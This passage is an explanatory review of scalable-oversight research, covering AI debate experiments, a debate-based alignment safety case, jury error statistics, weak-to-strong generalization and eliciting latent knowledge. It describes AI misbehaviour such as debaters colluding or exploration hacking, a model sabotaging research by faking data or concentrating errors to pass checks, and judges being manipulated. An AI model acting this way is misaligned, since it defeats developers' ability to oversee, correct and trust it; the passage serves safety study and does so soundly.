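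The word limit keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge with text, but it could also prevent him from explaining the kind of error that a judge most needs help with. He can point out in 50 words that Alice divided by zero. If she relied on a theorem whose conditions don't hold in one unusual case, he may need several hundred words to explain why to a weaker judge. Yet even at 150 words he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

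Better critics alone may not solve this. The team trained Bob with the true answers while Alice stayed fixed. He learned to say accurately whether her answer was right, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or its verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from.

The judge's task was also harder than necessary because it had to rule on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if one of her steps is wrong. So even when Bob exposed a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was correct. The game that Irving and colleagues proposed was meant to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

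### From giving verdicts to writing rules

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes the research plan behind Anthropic's early experiments, in which a person would act as judge. The judge would practise on questions with known answers, and would side with a debater only after seeing a fully satisfactory case. If neither debater made one, the question would stay open. Bowman worried that people might have blind spots that no amount of practice could remove.

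Under DeepMind's plan, a model judges the debates. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, and training needs verdicts on many attempts, far faster than people could read them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and change the rules when something goes wrong. For example, the team introduced the word limit after noticing that Bob was winning by writing too much.

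Auditing takes less human work than judging every answer, but auditors still have to recognise a bad answer when they see one. If a trick appears in 5% of debates, someone who reads 60 debates at random has about a 95% chance of coming across it. Anyone would notice a solution that pretends to be the judge, and an invented quotation is easy to check against the original, but a false step in an advanced proof is as hard to spot in an audit as it is anywhere else.

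In DeepMind's experiment, the researchers could tell when the judge was failing because they knew the true answers to the competition mathematics problems. Most tasks that debate is meant for have no known answers. The judge may also find it harder to tell a persuasive but empty argument from a sound one on questions of taste or open-ended research. The theoretical guarantee requires both debaters to try to win, so it would not cover a pair that colluded.

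For tasks without clear answers, the team suggests training smaller models and replacing ground truth with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training. This would make experiments on such tasks possible, but it would not help a developer training its most capable model, because there would be no stronger model to check the results.

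## The 2025 safety case and the human errors it must survive

A developer who has trained a model by debate still has to decide whether it is safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute outline one for a model trained by debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

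The 2025 safety case considers an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy of the model answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, does one to two weeks' worth of human work in about 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

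The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has made the model good at debate.
2. A model that is good at debate gives honest answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster in this setting.

"Honest" here means correct, so even an innocent mistake counts as an error. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

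### Debaters who hold back

To support the first claim, a developer would need a proof that good enough debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and signs that further training no longer improves them. The developer must also show that training stopped because neither debater could do much better, not because it got stuck. There is little evidence for this. Efficient methods can solve similar games that are small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between neural networks is too large to write out this way.

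Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. Suppose Bob could expose a certain kind of lie with a counterargument but never uses it. Training can only reinforce what he does, so his reward levels off and training looks complete to the developer.

Collusion between the debaters would look much the same. Alice and Bob may be the same network, and could both leave certain falsehoods unchallenged. The reward discourages this, because Bob gives up a win whenever he stays silent. Training would also strengthen any objection he did make, so the collusion can last only if he almost never objects.

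The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that neither debater is passing up much reward. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, her strategy probably has no large weakness, unless Bob is still holding back. Another is to sample many attempts from a weaker, trusted model, but this gives only a minimum estimate of how well a debater ought to play. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

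The judge could also collude, since a model that imitates human verdicts would decide most debates. A developer might show that this model isn't capable of such deception, but doing so will become harder as judge models improve.

### From winning debates to correct answers

Nobody can check the model's answers directly, so the second claim relies on a hypothetical process called M. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated people judge where each line of argument ends. Running M would take far too much computation. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are nearly always true.

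Obfuscated arguments could make debate differ from M. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, so the model would be useful only for questions with stable arguments.

M could also be wrong. An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail without being able to explain why step by step, so M would miss some truths. More worryingly, it could accept a falsehood if a word changes meaning between claims. Suppose one judge confirms that a model is "robust", meaning it copes with spelling mistakes, and another confirms that "robust" models resist deliberate attacks. Each judge sees only one claim and rules correctly, but it doesn't follow that this model resists attacks. Cross-examination would help, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

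*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a later paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, shares three authors with the safety case and raises a further difficulty. It argues that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. For instance, twelve studies that share a faulty benchmark might look like twelve separate reasons to believe something. The paper warns that AI systems doing research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone.

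*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps detect sabotage in research code. It used a benchmark of real code and subtly sabotaged versions, which people find hard to tell apart. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single model judge. Having many agents each look for one specific kind of sabotage did somewhat better, but the difference was within the noise. The work is early and unfinished, and it did not test whether debate can train a model not to sabotage research.

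### How many mistakes are too many?

A model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, so to support the third claim, the company never stops training it. The company uses debate to check every answer and action, and regularly retrains the model on the results. A separately trained checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

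This works only when the stakes are low enough that a few bad decisions can't do much damage before the next round of training. If a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and the company retrains the model every 50 decisions, the company can lose no more than £50,000 between rounds. No retraining schedule helps if a single decision could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't meet this condition. They hope that earlier systems will meet it and could do the research needed to make later ones safe.

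The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose it requires ten in one run, and the model takes 1,000 actions per run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, an average of one per run. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But a saboteur could concentrate its mistakes, making ten in every tenth run and none in the others, and still have the same average. The developer therefore needs to know how the errors are distributed across runs, as well as that their average rate is low.

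Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They reset the data centre so that runs can't build on each other, though they concede that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. A long series of papers that are misleading but never technically false could also get past the safeguards.

Current error rates are far above 0.1%. Even at its best, Alice, the debater that Google DeepMind trained in 2026, got about a quarter of its competition problems wrong. Most of these errors probably came from a lack of skill, but they have to be counted in the safety case too.

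### Errors that cancel out and errors that add up

The safety case assumes that people, or models imitating them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The problem is systematic errors, which recur in the same direction, as when people keep accepting a false claim because it fits what they already believe. Random errors are not a problem because they fall in both directions and average out over a long training run.

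In the table, each juror is right 70% of the time on average. In the second column, every question is equally hard and the jurors' errors are independent. In the remaining columns, 75 of every 100 questions are ordinary and each juror gets them right 80% of the time. The other 25 are misleading, and each juror gets them right only 40% of the time.

| Jurors voting | Random errors only | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Ordinary and misleading together |
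|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 98% | 27% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | over 99.9% | 15% | 79% |

Voting nearly eliminates the random errors, but it increases errors on the misleading questions. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* explains that adding independent voters who are each right less than half the time makes a wrong verdict more likely.

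Training can make the damage much greater. If Alice learns to steer every debate towards the misleading questions, the jury of 25 drops from being right 79% of the time to 15%, even though the jurors haven't changed. The jury would still score 79% on a test with a normal mix of questions.

A developer could compare people's verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and look for known biases elsewhere. Neither check would reveal a bias nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the original debate proposal and the safety case, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the evidence of tolerable behaviour comes from training models that are still below human level in many ways. He thinks their behaviour could change suddenly as they pass that level.

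### Letting Bob overrule the judge

A debate protocol could allow for some systematic errors even if nobody knows where they are. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may mark up to 1% of all possible questions, and whenever the debate puts one of these to a person, he can replace the person's answer with his own.

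Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions, so Bob can mark ten. Alice's argument needs a majority of 30 human judgements, and all 30 favour her. Bob can reverse ten, but the remaining 20 are still a majority, so she wins. If she needed all 30, he could beat her by reversing one. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would still hold despite errors on any 1% of the questions.

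The guarantee depends on which questions the 1% refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, while trained debaters ask them very different ones. All ten errors in the example could be among the few questions that debates reach. If Bob may mark only 1% of those questions, he can't mark all ten errors. A developer can watch the trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but still has to assume that people are right about nearly all of them.

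A reader, Wei Dai, pointed out in a comment that counting from a much broader set of questions creates the opposite problem. Out of a million possible questions, Bob could mark 10,000, easily enough to include every judgement that bears on Alice's claim, so she would lose even when she was right.

In the same comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose the percentage without true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers. He also suggested raising the percentage until the model stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", and it is hard to see why it would be safe, because the amount of interference a model can tolerate is unrelated to how often people are wrong.

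Bob's list of marked questions would also be too long to write out, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff is asked whether to reject each question, reset every time so that he stays consistent, and tested on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

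### Mixed juries

A developer could choose judges who make different mistakes instead of correcting one judge's regular mistakes. Suppose a statistician, a programmer and a biologist judge the same 100 questions, and each gets ten wrong. Their majority verdict is always right if no two of them get the same question wrong, but if all three get the same ten wrong, it is no more accurate than any one of them.

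Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for such juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they show that judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and give theoretical reasons why a diverse jury might reduce the risk. They also stress that a jury must be reliable on the worst claims a debater could lead it to, not only on average.

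Carro's team tested some of these ideas with model judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, a minority judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 16.5% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. But the judges in the mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, which may explain the improvement. When human judges discussed a debate with two models, their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. The debaters also defended assigned statements and weren't searching for the jury's weakest point, so the experiment doesn't cover the worst case.

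Different models may not differ enough for this to work. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between jurors' errors on a benchmark for model judges, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The correlation was at least 0.94 for copies of Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. At 0.7, nine jurors are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Juries drawn from several model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, at least when all the jurors had the same instructions.

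### If people can't check even the small pieces

Debate and amplification both end with something a person can judge, which may not be possible for some questions. Three lines of research try to get true answers to those questions by relying on knowledge already in the model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, studies training on labels that contain mistakes. A weak model, standing in for people, labels questions, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The hope is that the strong model can already do the task and needs the labels only to show it which task to do. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 90% if trained on correct labels. If it scores 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap.

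GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an adjustment encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. It recovered much less of its ability when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The approach needs the teacher's errors to be hard to learn, which is less likely if they are systematic. The OpenAI team warned that future models may imitate human errors very easily because they are trained on so much human writing.

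In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Moses Charikar and colleagues proved that, for certain problems of predicting numbers, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher. The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth. A developer can confirm success only on questions with known answers. For other questions, as Bowkis and colleagues note, someone has to predict how the model will generalise.

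In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the research problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting answers from a model's internal state. In their main example, a model guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and hold a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look normal, but the model's internal state might register the theft. The developer trains a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from that internal state.

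People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. In all of those cases, a reporter that answers from the model's information gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads the person. The method therefore depends on finding a training strategy that favours the first reporter, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu found possible counterexamples to every strategy they considered.

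Researchers can test partial solutions on models deliberately trained to give wrong answers. Alex Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), trained models to make systematic errors whenever a certain keyword appeared. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity recovered about three quarters of the performance lost when the keyword was present, even on questions harder than those used to train it. A model that learned to deceive without being deliberately trained to do so might store its knowledge differently.

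Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, who also led the 2024 experiment on misleading evaluators, and colleagues had a model label a set of examples itself. Their algorithm searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels.

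The method relies on truth being the pattern that best ties the labels together, but a popular misconception can be just as coherent. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already found this problem in an earlier consistency-based method, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added a fictional character's opinion to each text, the method could detect the opinion instead of the truth. Wen's team also found that their algorithm can't elicit a concept that isn't already natural to the model, such as an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. In both studies, the researchers could tell what the method had found only because they already had the correct labels.
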